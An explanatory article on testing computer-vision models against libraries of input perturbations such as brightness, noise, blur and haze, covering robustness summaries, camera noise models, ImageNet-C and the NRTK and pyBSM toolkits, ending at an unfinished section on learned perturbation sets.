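# Testing AI models against libraries of input perturbations

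## How library testing differs from testing one example at a time

A perturbation is a change to a model's input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a vision model that recognises a stop sign in a photograph taken at noon should also recognise it in a darker one taken at dusk. Many models do not do this reliably. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine categories of everyday image change, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast, and found that the models were generally not robust.

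A perturbation library is a stated set of changes to a model's input, with the range of each change and the combinations that the tester permits. Testing against a library measures how the model behaves across all of these conditions. In the more familiar kind of robustness test, the tester starts from a single image and searches for a way to change every pixel by a tiny amount that makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, remark that this adversarial testing became so popular that "robustness" often means nothing else in the literature. A model can pass either kind of test and fail the other, so a test report that uses the word "robustness" needs to specify which kind it means.

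### Perturbations, families and libraries

A perturbation family is a rule T for changing an input, with an adjustable number θ (theta) that sets the strength of the change. Applying the rule to an input x gives the changed input T(x, θ). *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) changes brightness by adding the same constant β to every pixel, so that T(x, β) = x + β, and changes contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant α, so that T(x, α) = αx. Some families need several numbers. The rain effect in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (Otte, Yang and Oswan, 2024) has six, including the density, angle and speed of the rain.

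Testers often replace a continuous range of strengths with a few fixed severity levels. A condition is one complete setting of all the library's parameters, such as brightness level 2 with blur level 1 and everything else at zero. The number of conditions grows quickly. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the example of three families with six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 conditions.

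A perturbed input T(x, θ) is valid if its correct answer is unchanged and it could occur in use. Enough darkening, for example, turns any photograph black, and no model could then recognise a sign in it. Otte and colleagues cap the strength of each perturbation because an optimiser that can set contrast to zero will find only trivial failures. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, keep pixel values within their physical limits because a mistake on an input that cannot exist is irrelevant.

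The term "perturbation library" has no settled definition. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, use "library" for a complete, finite set of families, levels and combinations, and this is the sense that matters for judging a test. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) the same word refers to a software package, PerturbationDrive, that applies several dozen image changes. Neighbouring terms overlap with both:

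- A *perturbation set* is any set of allowed changes, including sets that a program learns from recorded examples, as in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020).
- A *corruption benchmark* is a published collection of test data with the changes already applied, such as Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C.
- A *semantic perturbation*, in the usage of Arif and colleagues, is a change that people can name and grade, such as blur, brightness or zoom. Otte and colleagues call much the same thing a natural perturbation.

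### The standard test of a single example

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, which here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the standard per-example test, the tester picks an image x and a small bound ε (epsilon), and allows each pixel to move up or down independently by at most ε. The model has per-example robustness on x if its answer stays the same under every such change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the bound by the precision of the data. Digital images commonly store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that.

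The tester then searches for a counterexample. In the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the tester computes whether increasing or decreasing each pixel would raise the model's error, then moves the pixel by the full ε in that direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard tool. This method repeats the process in smaller steps and pulls back any pixel that has left its permitted range.

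One failing image refutes a claim of robustness, but an unsuccessful search does not prove it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a given attack may miss the worst change. When they started the search from 100,000 random points for each of five images, the final errors clustered closely, without extreme outliers. This is reassuring, but isolated worse points could still exist. Only verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, can rule them out.

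Gradient-based search does not carry over directly to libraries. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports a test of an aircraft's camera system under roll, a single-parameter family, over ranges from ±2° to ±30°. A gradient-based attack got stuck in local minima and did no better than random sampling, while a method that searches the whole range found more failures at every range tested. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports a similar result for rotations combined with shifts, where trying a grid of settings found the most failures. A grid search is practical for that family because it has only three parameters, but it is infeasible when thousands of pixels vary independently.

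### What a passed test can establish

Here f(x) is the model's answer on x, and y is the correct answer. The term "robustness" commonly covers four claims, which differ in what the tester holds fixed.

| Claim | What must be true | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| One input under one change | f(T(x, θ)) = y for one chosen x and one chosen θ | A single run of the model |
| One input under all small pixel changes | f(x + δ) = y for every δ that moves no pixel by more than ε | In practice, a proof |
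| One input under all lighting settings | f(T(x, θ)) = y for every θ in the stated range | A proof, or a run at each setting if the settings are finite in number |
| A whole test set under a whole library | f(T(x, θ)) = y for every x in the test set and every condition θ in the library | The same evidence, for every input and every condition |

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) checked fifteen vision systems, including commercial ones, against claims about whole ranges of rotation, contrast or brightness, and found thousands of violations.

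The word "local" causes some confusion because researchers use it in two senses. Downing and Bultan use it for robustness around a single input, and object that such a result may not generalise to the whole network. Arif and colleagues use it for a test that covers thousands of images but only one kind of change. A claim about the whole test set under the whole library is not local in either sense, but it still covers only the images in that set. Extending it to untested images requires an assumption about where new images come from, which statistical definitions of robustness make explicit.

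The claim about the whole test set also almost always has exceptions. Testers therefore report shares, and which share they choose matters a good deal.

### A classifier with two pixels

A very small linear model is enough to show why small pixel changes and lighting changes need separate tests. Suppose that a classifier receives two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂.

The model outputs "sign" when s is above zero and "no sign" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.5) shows a sign and scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. Its margin is therefore 0.5, meaning the output changes only if the score falls by at least that much.

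A uniform brightness shift adds the same β, between −0.2 and 0.2, to both pixels and changes the score by 3β − 2β = β. The score stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so the classifier is right at every setting. If each pixel can instead change independently by up to the same 0.2, the most harmful change lowers x₁ by 0.2, which reduces the score by 0.6, and raises x₂ by 0.2, which reduces it by another 0.4. The score drops by 1.0 to −0.5, and the classifier gets the resulting input, (0.3, 0.7), wrong.

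The difference comes from the signs of the weights. Changing each pixel independently can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 1.0. A brightness shift moves it by β times the signed sum, here β × (3 − 2), because positive and negative weights offset each other. The gap tends to widen with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if a linear model has n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, the score can move by up to εmn, which grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the worst change with ε = 0.25. Random noise of the same size is a far weaker test because its effects on the score average out to zero.

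Passing the pixel test does not guarantee passing the brightness test, or the reverse. A model that passes the pixel test also withstands brightness shifts of up to 0.2, because each of them is a permitted pixel change. A shift of 0.4 is not permitted, since it moves both pixels by twice the bound. A second classifier has the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, which is 1.5 on the same input (0.5, 0.5). Independent changes of up to 0.2 can lower this score by at most 1.0, to 0.5, so the classifier is certain to pass the pixel test. Darkening by 0.4 gives (0.1, 0.1) and a score of −0.5, so it fails the brightness test. The first classifier fails the pixel test but still answers correctly at (0.1, 0.1), where its score is 0.1.

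Plotted on graph paper, the permitted pixel changes form a square around the input, and the brightness settings form a diagonal line through its centre. Most of the square lies off the line. The line extends past two corners of the square, and with the larger range, half of it lies outside.

Shifts of this size are ordinary in libraries. The strongest brightness setting in *DeepTest* adds 100 to each pixel, about 0.39 of the usual 0 to 255 range. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example changed a photograph imperceptibly, with a bound of 0.007.

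### Three summaries of the same results

Once a tester has run every image under every condition, the result is a grid of right and wrong answers. Here is a grid for four images and five brightness levels, where level 0 is the original photograph:

| | Level −2 | Level −1 | Level 0 | Level +1 | Level +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | right | right | right | right | right |
| Image B | wrong | right | right | right | right |
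| Image C | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| Image D | right | right | right | right | wrong |

Average robustness is the share of all input-condition pairs that the model gets right, which is 17 of 20, or 85%. Worst-condition accuracy is the lowest share it gets right in any one column, which is 3 of 4, or 75%. Worst-case robustness is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every condition. Only image A meets that standard, so worst-case robustness is 1 of 4, or 25%.

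This model (P) makes exactly three mistakes, as do two others, Q and R. Model Q makes all three on image D, at levels −2, +1 and +2. Model R makes one each on images B, C and D, all at level −2.

| Model | Average robustness | Accuracy of the worst condition | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: three images, three levels | 85% | 75% | 25% |
| Q: one image, three levels | 85% | 75% | 75% |
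| R: three images, one level | 85% | 25% | 25% |

All three models have the same average accuracy, but an engineer would respond differently to each. Model R has trouble with darkness, which more dark training images might fix or a rule against night-time use might avoid. Model Q has trouble with one picture. Model P has the same accuracy as model Q at each separate level, so readers cannot distinguish the two from a report that lists accuracy level by level, as most do. Wan and Wang observe the same in their own grids, where equal accuracies can hide whether errors are concentrated on one question or spread over many.

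With f(T(x, θ)) = y counted as 1 and any other answer as 0, the summaries differ only in where the minimum stands:

- average robustness = mean over x and θ
- accuracy of the worst condition = minimum over θ of the mean over x
- worst-case robustness = mean over x of the minimum over θ

Worst-case robustness can never exceed the accuracy of the worst condition, since an image that passes under every condition also passes under the worst one. With equal weights, the accuracy of the worst condition can never exceed the average. Adding conditions to a library can lower worst-case robustness but never raise it, so worst-case figures from libraries of different sizes are not comparable.

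Papers use different names for these quantities, and "worst-case" is the least reliable of them. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), the "Worst-Case Drop" is the largest loss of accuracy over 133 settings, so it describes the worst condition. *Invariance-inducing regularization* reports "grid accuracy", which is worst-case robustness over a grid of rotations and shifts. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for adversarial robustness puts the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, it applies the same change to every image, although they describe changes tailored to the classifier. Mądry and colleagues put the worst case inside the average, so each image gets its own worst change.

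The gap between average and worst-case results depends on the model and the library, but it can be large. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found significantly higher accuracy under a random rotation or shift than under the worst one in the allowed range. Training on randomly transformed images improved accuracy under random changes but did not significantly improve it under the worst change. More recently, Wan and Wang tested models that answer questions about pictures. Their library combines five image families with five text families at four levels each, which makes 400 joint conditions per question. They took the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly on the original input and under all 40 changes to image or text alone. The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions, but 26–29% of the questions had at least one failure. The models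 therefore failed an affected question in fewer than ten of its 400 conditions on average.

This 26–29% is the residual failure, the share of inputs that pass a reduced test but fail elsewhere in the library. Here, the reduced test consisted of the original input and the 40 single changes.

One weakness of average robustness is that it depends on which perturbations the tester includes in the library. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) leaves out JPEG compression because a standard model scored above 0.97 on it, compared with 0.81 on Gaussian noise. Including it would have raised the mean without making the model any more robust. The paper also warns that the average counts some abilities twice when perturbation families overlap, so that robustness to one brings robustness to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich define their average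 over how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but a plain mean over severity levels matches this only if all levels occur equally often.

Even for a single condition, overall accuracy can hide changes in the results for individual images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fall in accuracy equals the share of images that turn from right to wrong minus the share that turn from wrong to right. If a tenth of the images change in each direction, accuracy stays the same. It also stays the same when a model keeps its correct answer but its confidence drops below the threshold at which the surrounding system accepts answers. It therefore seems sensible to keep the whole grid of image-by-image results and compute the summaries from it afterwards.

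### Attackers and conditions of use

Pixel-bounded tests model an attacker. Mądry and colleagues use the set of allowed changes to represent the attacker's power to manipulate the input, and they ask whether anyone with that power could fool the model. Even a very improbable change counts, because the attacker will look for it. Counting such changes also makes the test a poor guide to ordinary use. Goodfellow and colleagues say these inputs are unlikely to occur naturally, and Otte and colleagues consider common disturbances such as rain, fog and blur the more practical concern.

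Libraries simulate the conditions in which a model is used. The NRTK software toolkit has a brightness module meant to imitate dawn, dusk and bright midday, though NRTK's *Extreme Illumination Simulation Module* states that a uniform adjustment does not reproduce the full physics of light. Otte and colleagues describe natural perturbations as an open set, since another kind can always be added, whereas a pixel bound completely defines its set of changes. Passing a library test therefore applies only to the families of perturbations that the tester thought to include.

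The two purposes overlap somewhat. Otte and colleagues searched a library of twelve natural perturbations as an attacker would, looking for the chain of six that did the most damage to a model that finds railway tracks in pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against pixel attacks gave substantial robustness to common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it. One kind of test may therefore provide some evidence about the results of the other, but it cannot replace it.

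*DeepTest* was an early attempt to test driving software under conditions it might meet in use rather than against attacks. Tian and colleagues tested three neural networks that compute a steering angle from camera pictures and had ranked highly in a self-driving contest run by the online school Udacity. In one experiment they applied seven families of perturbations, with ten settings each, to 1,000 photographs, producing 70,000 new ones. They didn't have to work out the right steering angle for each new picture, because a car should steer about the same way under different lighting, in fog or with slight blur. The tool flagged a picture when the squared steering error, measured against the human driver's angle for the original, exceeded a chosen multiple of the model's usual error. It found thousands of such failures.

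Tian and colleagues also wanted to combine changes, but judged that there were too many combinations to test them all. They had the program pick pairs of changes at random and keep those that activated new neurons, the individual computing units of the network. They measured progress by the share of neurons activated, a choice that Otte and colleagues note was later criticized. This share is one example of coverage, a general term for how much a test has examined, which means little unless one knows what the tester counted. For a library, it is natural to count conditions, or pairs of input and condition. Neurons are a poor substitute because, in one component of the Udacity models, 100 unaltered photographs already activated 97% of them.

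## Defining lighting changes and sensor noise

A tester has to write down a library of perturbations before counting the conditions in it. The most exact way to write it down is with formulas, because anyone with the same photographs can then repeat the test. Lighting changes and sensor noise are a good first case because the simplest formulas for them produce errors that a tester can calculate.

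### Four formulas for lighting

A pixel value x again runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some formulas produce values outside this range, so the program clips them, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The table shows four common families and their effects on a dark, a medium and a bright pixel.

| Family | Formula before clipping | What it roughly imitates | Setting | 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become |
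|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive brightness | x + β | An even veil of stray light, or an error in the camera's black level | β = −0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.65 |
| Gain | gx | More or less light on the scene, or a different exposure time | g = 0.5 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 |
| Gamma | x^γ | A different tone curve in the camera's processing | γ = 2 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.81 |
| Contrast | m + c(x − m), here with m = 0.5 | Flat light (c below 1) or harsh light (c above 1) | c = 0.5 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 |

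The first three settings all darken the mid-tone pixel to 0.25, but they affect the other two pixels differently. Subtracting 0.25 turns every pixel below 0.25 black, so any detail among those pixels disappears. Gain preserves the ratios between pixels, and gamma leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. A model that reads dark road markings could therefore pass one of these tests and fail another, even though all three make the picture look darker.

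The name of a lighting change does not reliably identify its formula. *DeepTest* calls αx a contrast change, but OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* uses the same formula for a brightness setting, where 0.5 halves the brightness of the image. A test report therefore needs to include the equation.

A definition of a lighting change also needs to say what the pixel values measure. Most image files store values roughly proportional to the light raised to the power 1/2.2, which leaves more levels for dark tones. Halving a stored value therefore reduces the light it represents to about 22% of the original (0.5 to the power 2.2), while halving the light multiplies the stored value by about 0.73. To simulate half the light, the tester should undo this encoding, multiply by 0.5 and apply the encoding again. *Image Formation Concepts*, part of the documentation for the open-source camera simulator pyBSM, similarly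 says that users who convert pixel values to raw sensor values need to account for the sensor's non-linear encoding.

Large brightness changes destroy image detail through clipping and rounding. NRTK's documentation uses gains of 0.15 and 3.5 as its examples of very dark and very bright pictures. On an ordinary 8-bit image, with values from 0 to 255, a gain of 0.15 reduces 256 levels to 39, while a gain of 3.5 turns every value above 72 white. Real sensors saturate too, because each pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, but a camera can record the detail in an overexposed window once the light falls. Darkening a photograph by formula can't recover that detail, so a window that is solid white in the original becomes solid grey. Whatever range the tester chooses, they should at least check how many pixels each setting clips.

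### What a uniform formula omits

All four formulas apply the same rule to every pixel, but sunlight affects different parts of a picture differently. A shadow darkens only part of the picture, and its edge depends on the sun's position and the shape of whatever blocks it. A low sun brightens one side of an object and leaves the other dark. Lamplight is redder than daylight, so it changes the three colour channels by different amounts, and glare adds light around a bright source.

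A fuller formula for colour channel c at position p is

x′(c, p) = clip[ g(c) · s(p) · x(c, p) + v(c, p) ],

where g is a gain for each colour, s is a map of light and shade, and v is stray light. Plain gain is the special case in which g is the same for all colours, s is 1 everywhere and v is 0. Haze fits the fuller formula as well. In the usual textbook model, it multiplies each pixel by a fraction t and adds (1 − t) times the colour of the sky, with t falling as distance grows. The colour gains are easy to set, but a realistic s or v requires the three-dimensional shape of the scene, which a photograph doesn't record. This is one reason why some researchers learn perturbations from recorded examples instead.

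NRTK's brightness module, BrightnessPerturber, does not model shadows, glare or light that varies across the scene, according to its developers. They recommend it for early screening and list shadows and night as related risks. NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* has a separate module for lens flare. Passing a brightness sweep is therefore evidence that a model tolerates changes in exposure, but much weaker evidence that it works at dusk, when shadows are long, the light changes colour and fewer photons reach the camera.

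### How a camera produces noise

Noise enters a picture partway through its formation. pyBSM's documentation follows the light from the scene through the atmosphere and the lens to the sensor and its electronics. With the processing that comes afterwards, the order is roughly as follows:

1. The air and the lens blur the light. Movement of the camera or the subject during the exposure blurs it further.
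2. Each pixel converts some of the arriving photons into electrons. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures give slightly different counts. This variation is photon noise, or shot noise.
3. A few electrons appear without any light (dark current), and the circuits add an error when they read out the charge (read noise).
4. The camera converts the charge into a number with a limited count of bits. A pixel that has reached its capacity records white.
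5. Software fills in missing colours, reduces noise, sharpens the picture and applies the tone curve.
6. Compression, such as JPEG, discards fine detail and leaves artefacts of its own.

Shot noise depends on the amount of light. If a pixel detects N photons on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of √N. Read noise, r, stays the same however bright the scene is. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

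SNR = N / √(N + r²).

Suppose a pixel detects 100 photons and the read noise is 5 electrons. The total noise is √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2, and the SNR is 100 / 11.2 ≈ 8.9. With a quarter of the light, the pixel detects 25 photons, the noise is √(25 + 25) ≈ 7.1, and the SNR falls to about 3.5. With shot noise alone, the SNR would have halved, from 10 to 5. Read noise makes the loss worse because it stays the same as the light decreases.

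These pixels are dim by the standards of a good camera. The example sensor in pyBSM's documentation, a Sony IMX455, has a read noise between 1.0 and 3.7 electrons and holds up to 51,000 electrons per pixel. At full capacity, shot noise limits its SNR to about 226, and with a tenth of that light, to about 71. A camera may therefore take daylight photographs with almost no visible noise but grainy ones at night.

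Norman Koren of Imatest, a company that makes software for measuring image quality, adds a third source. In Koren (2026), in *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation*, the noise at normalised brightness V is

σ(V) = √(k_dark² + k_shot² · V + k_PRNU² · V²).

The first term covers read noise and all other noise that doesn't depend on light, and the second is shot noise. The third comes from slight differences in sensitivity between pixels. It grows in proportion to the light and forms a pattern that stays fixed from one picture to the next.

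The usual noise perturbations correspond only roughly to these terms. Gaussian noise of constant strength resembles the first. Speckle noise, which NRTK's *Apply Photometric Perturbations* describes as multiplicative, grows with brightness like the third, although a program usually draws a new pattern for every image. Shot noise grows with the square root of brightness, which neither of these reproduces. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels white or black, matches none of the three terms and is closer to a transmission fault.

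A tester can measure the three coefficients for a particular camera. Koren photographs a test chart with patches from very dark to very bright, saves the raw file, measures the average and noise of each patch, and fits the formula to the results. The fit divides each error by the measured noise power, because otherwise the bright patches would dominate and the dark term would be unreliable. The tester must also subtract any constant that the camera adds to its raw values. Koren then applies the fitted noise to a simulated chart and fits the formula again. The new coefficients differ from the originals by about 3% for the dark term, 1% for shot noise and 9% for the fixed pattern.

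### Why light and noise should vary together

Multiplying a photograph by a quarter does not reproduce a scene with a quarter of the light. It scales down the noise together with the signal, so the SNR stays where it was:

| Picture | Signal | Noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright scene | 100 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| Same scene with a quarter of the light | 25 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Bright picture multiplied by a quarter | 25 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
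| Dim scene after the camera amplifies it fourfold | 100 | 28.3 | 3.5 |

A library that darkens clean photographs by formula tests whether a model can read dark pictures without noise. Photographs taken in dim light are noisy, and they may not end up dark, because many cameras amplify a weak signal until the picture has normal brightness. A tester who includes only dark pictures would miss those with normal brightness and heavy grain.

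The missing noise can be calculated. If a pixel originally detected N photons and the light falls to a fraction g, the program should multiply the pixel by g and then add random noise with variance

g(1 − g)N + (1 − g²)r².

In the example, the variance of the added noise is 18.75 + 23.44 ≈ 42.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 photons. Combined with the scaled-down original noise, this produces the correct total standard deviation of 7.1 photons. The calculation applies to raw values, before any tone curve or noise reduction, and requires knowing how many photons a given pixel value represents. For a photograph from the internet, this is unknown, so the tester has to assume a camera.

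Koren checked a simulation of this kind against real photographs. To imitate very dim light, he reduced an ideal image to 1/32 of its brightness, applied the lens blur, the measured noise and the colour balance, and amplified the result 32 times. He compared simulated and real pictures by information capacity, a measure in bits per pixel that combines contrast, sharpness and noise. Both had much lower capacity in dim light than in bright light, and their dim-light capacities differed by only about 12%. The check covers only one 24-megapixel camera and the edges on a test chart, but it shows that a formula with measured coefficients can come close to real low light, which plain darkening can't do.

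A camera can compensate for dim light with a longer exposure, which collects more photons but increases motion blur. Less light therefore leads to more noise, more blur or both, depending on the camera's settings. If a library treats brightness, noise and blur as independent families, it will contain many conditions that no camera produces, such as a very dark picture with no grain. It is more realistic to make the light level the parameter and compute the noise and blur from it.

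The order of the operations also matters. A program that simulates lens blur and sensor noise should apply the blur first, as a lens does, then add the noise, and compress the image last. Suppose that the noise in an even grey area has a standard deviation of 5, and that the blur replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block. If the program adds the noise before blurring, the averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 1.7. If it blurs first, the standard deviation stays at 5.

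### ImageNet-C and the fixed suite

In 2019, few testers built libraries from measured cameras. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common yardstick, partly to stop researchers from moving the goalposts or reporting only their best results. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 families of perturbation at five severity levels each. This made 75 fixed conditions, which anyone could download:

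| Category | Families |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies these families one at a time. Testing every combination of the 15 families, with five severity levels plus "no change" for each, would require 6¹⁵ conditions, or about 470 billion. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* notes that the suite also omits common changes such as occlusions, shifts and rotations, and introduces another benchmark for that reason. ImageNet-C adds noise to finished photographs, after the original camera has processed and compressed them, whereas in a camera the noise comes before those steps. The images then undergo a second, light JPEG compression when the benchmark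 saves its files.

Heavy fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across families. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network. For each family, they add up the model's error rates at the five severity levels and divide by AlexNet's total:

CE = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates).

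For instance, if AlexNet got 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of the pictures wrong at the five levels and another model got 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55% wrong, the other model's corruption error (CE) would be 170 / 300, or about 57%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over all 15 families. An mCE of 57% means that the model's error is, on average, 57% of AlexNet's, not that the model gets 57% of pictures wrong.

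A model can improve its mCE simply by becoming more accurate in general. The relative mCE removes this effect by subtracting each model's error on unaltered pictures first, so that it measures how much performance declines. The two scores can move in opposite directions, as the original results show:

| Network | Error on unaltered pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
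| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet under perturbation, but its accuracy fell slightly more from its own starting point. The ResNeXt networks improved on both scores. All of these networks date from the 2010s, and their scores don't show how a model from 2025 or 2026 would do. Liu and colleagues found shortcomings in large vision models in 2026, but they tested nine categories of change instead of these 15 families, so that finding can't be converted into an mCE.

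Comparisons also depend on each model's training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the suite's own perturbations, because the results would then overstate general robustness. They supplied four extra families of perturbations for use during development. It is hard to check whether a model was trained on the suite's perturbations if its developer does not disclose the training data.

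A companion suite, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. It presents sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes slightly, for example by sliding one pixel at a time, and counts how often the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. In sequences where the picture's scale changed, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout would score perfectly, so the test complements an accuracy test but can't replace one.

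### Simulating the sensor with NRTK and pyBSM

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is an open-source Python package from the software company Kitware. A tester gives it existing photographs, and it produces altered copies. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* divides its changes into three groups, which follow the path of the light:

- Pre-sensor changes alter the scene or the conditions before capture.
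- In-sensor changes simulate the noise, blur and rounding of the sensor.
- Post-sensor changes simulate compression and other later processing.

NRTK uses pyBSM for several of its optical and sensor changes. The tester describes a sensor (lens, pixel size, read noise, capacity and so on), a scenario (altitude, distance, haze, wind) and a reference image, and pyBSM computes how the image would look through that camera. It combines the blur from turbulence, vibration, diffraction, focus and the detector into a single function. The tester can then change a quantity that appears on a datasheet, such as exposure time, instead of an abstract "blur level 3". pyBSM treats the reference image as ideal and can only degrade it.

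A tester who leaves pyBSM's default settings unchanged can simulate a camera with almost no noise. According to its documentation, read noise and dark current default to zero, and the capacity of a pixel defaults to 100 million electrons, compared with 51,000 for the Sony sensor. A full pixel of that capacity would have a shot-noise SNR of 10,000. Anyone judging a test should therefore ask for all the sensor settings, including those left at their defaults.

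Labels need checking here as well, because NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* varies "noise" by changing the bit depth from 1 to 16. This changes how finely the camera rounds its values, but not its photon or read noise. The detections in one drone photograph changed significantly below about 9–10 bits and matched the original above that. The true camera was unknown, so the demonstration estimated its settings from an assumed altitude of 75 metres and an assumed height of 1.7 metres, or 58 pixels, for the people in the picture. The threshold was found for one photograph and an estimated camera, so it is a poor basis for buying hardware.

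Each combination of settings in a sweep requires a full pass over the dataset, and OpenTeams' tool for running NRTK saves only one score per combination. Those scores are not enough to compute worst-case robustness.

NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes the perturbations as "indicative rather than authoritative". As of February 2026, the developers had verified that the code computes what it should and gives the same output for the same random seed, but the comparison with real degraded pictures was still in progress. They advise against using NRTK as the only validation of a model or for regulatory certification. They also warn that applying effects such as blur and noise one after another may not reproduce conditions in which they occur together.

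### From a parameter sweep to an accuracy curve

*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026), from Kitware, works through the whole procedure on a small scale. A hypothetical engineer must decide whether an object detector, YOLOv11, is fit for use on a drone. The test picture is one aerial photograph, in which the detector initially finds 5 people, 15 cars, 1 motorcycle and 2 trucks.

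These 23 detections serve as the reference. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. A detection counts as a match if the area its box shares with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. RichardWebster and Veenhuis first ran the procedure with no haze and got a score of exactly 1.0, which confirmed that it worked. They then ran the detector at 30 evenly spaced haze factors from 0 to 2.7 and plotted the score against the factor.

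The curve fell almost linearly and reached zero at a factor of about 2.5. Small objects disappeared before medium-sized ones. The engineers suggested stating in the test report that a factor of about 1.0 already erases small and background objects, and that use above 1.5 would require mitigation or further training.

That conclusion is more precise than the evidence allows. The sweep covers one photograph, and RichardWebster and Veenhuis say that a real analysis needs a more representative set. The detector is scored against its own original answers, so a mistake it repeats in the haze counts as a success. The haze factor also has no physical unit, whereas pyBSM ties its haze settings to visibility, such as 23 km or 5 km, which an operator could compare with a weather report. The engineers attribute part of the pattern to a depth map that puts the thickest fog at the horizon, but their printed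 code for the sweep sets only the haze factor. Without a depth map, NRTK treats the scene as flat. The small size of distant objects may explain the pattern on its own.

Their second sweep, with 0 to 275 water droplets on the lens in 15 settings, gave a rougher curve because the position of the droplets mattered as well as their number. Sensor noise has the same problem, because a condition such as "read noise 5" can produce many different pictures, and a single random seed tests only one of them for each image. RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend repeating the test with several seeds, although their own sweep used one.

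An older brightness sweep shows what labelled data add. In dpEmu's *Object detection*, a case study for a package that simulates faulty data, two detectors faced eight brightness settings on 5,000 pictures from COCO, a standard labelled collection. Their scores at mAP-50, which uses the same overlap rule, were as follows:

| Brightness setting | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
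| RetinaNet | 0.594 | 0.529 | 0.488 | 0.464 | 0.429 | 0.378 | 0.311 | 0.228 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.555 | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.420 | 0.381 | 0.321 | 0.255 |

The curves start well below 1 because the detectors also make mistakes on unaltered pictures, which the haze evaluation could not reveal. The curves cross between settings 0.8 and 1.0, so a tester who stopped the sweep at 0.8 would have found RetinaNet better at every setting. Over all eight settings, RetinaNet has the higher average, 0.428 against 0.421, but YOLOv3 has the higher score at the worst setting. NRTK's guidance for such crossings is to consider which conditions matter most in operation and to set the acceptable loss of performance before running the test.

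## Learning a library from recorded examples

For changes that no simple formula captures, such as moving shadows, a tester can photograph the same scene under different conditions and train a neural network, the generator, on the photographs. The generator takes a photograph and a short list of numbers, called a code, and returns the same scene under another condition. It replaces the formula T(x, θ), with the code in place of θ.

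Eric Wong and Zico Kolter developed this method in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. Later researchers used the learned sets for verification, and others generated test images with text-to-image models.

### Training the generator on pairs

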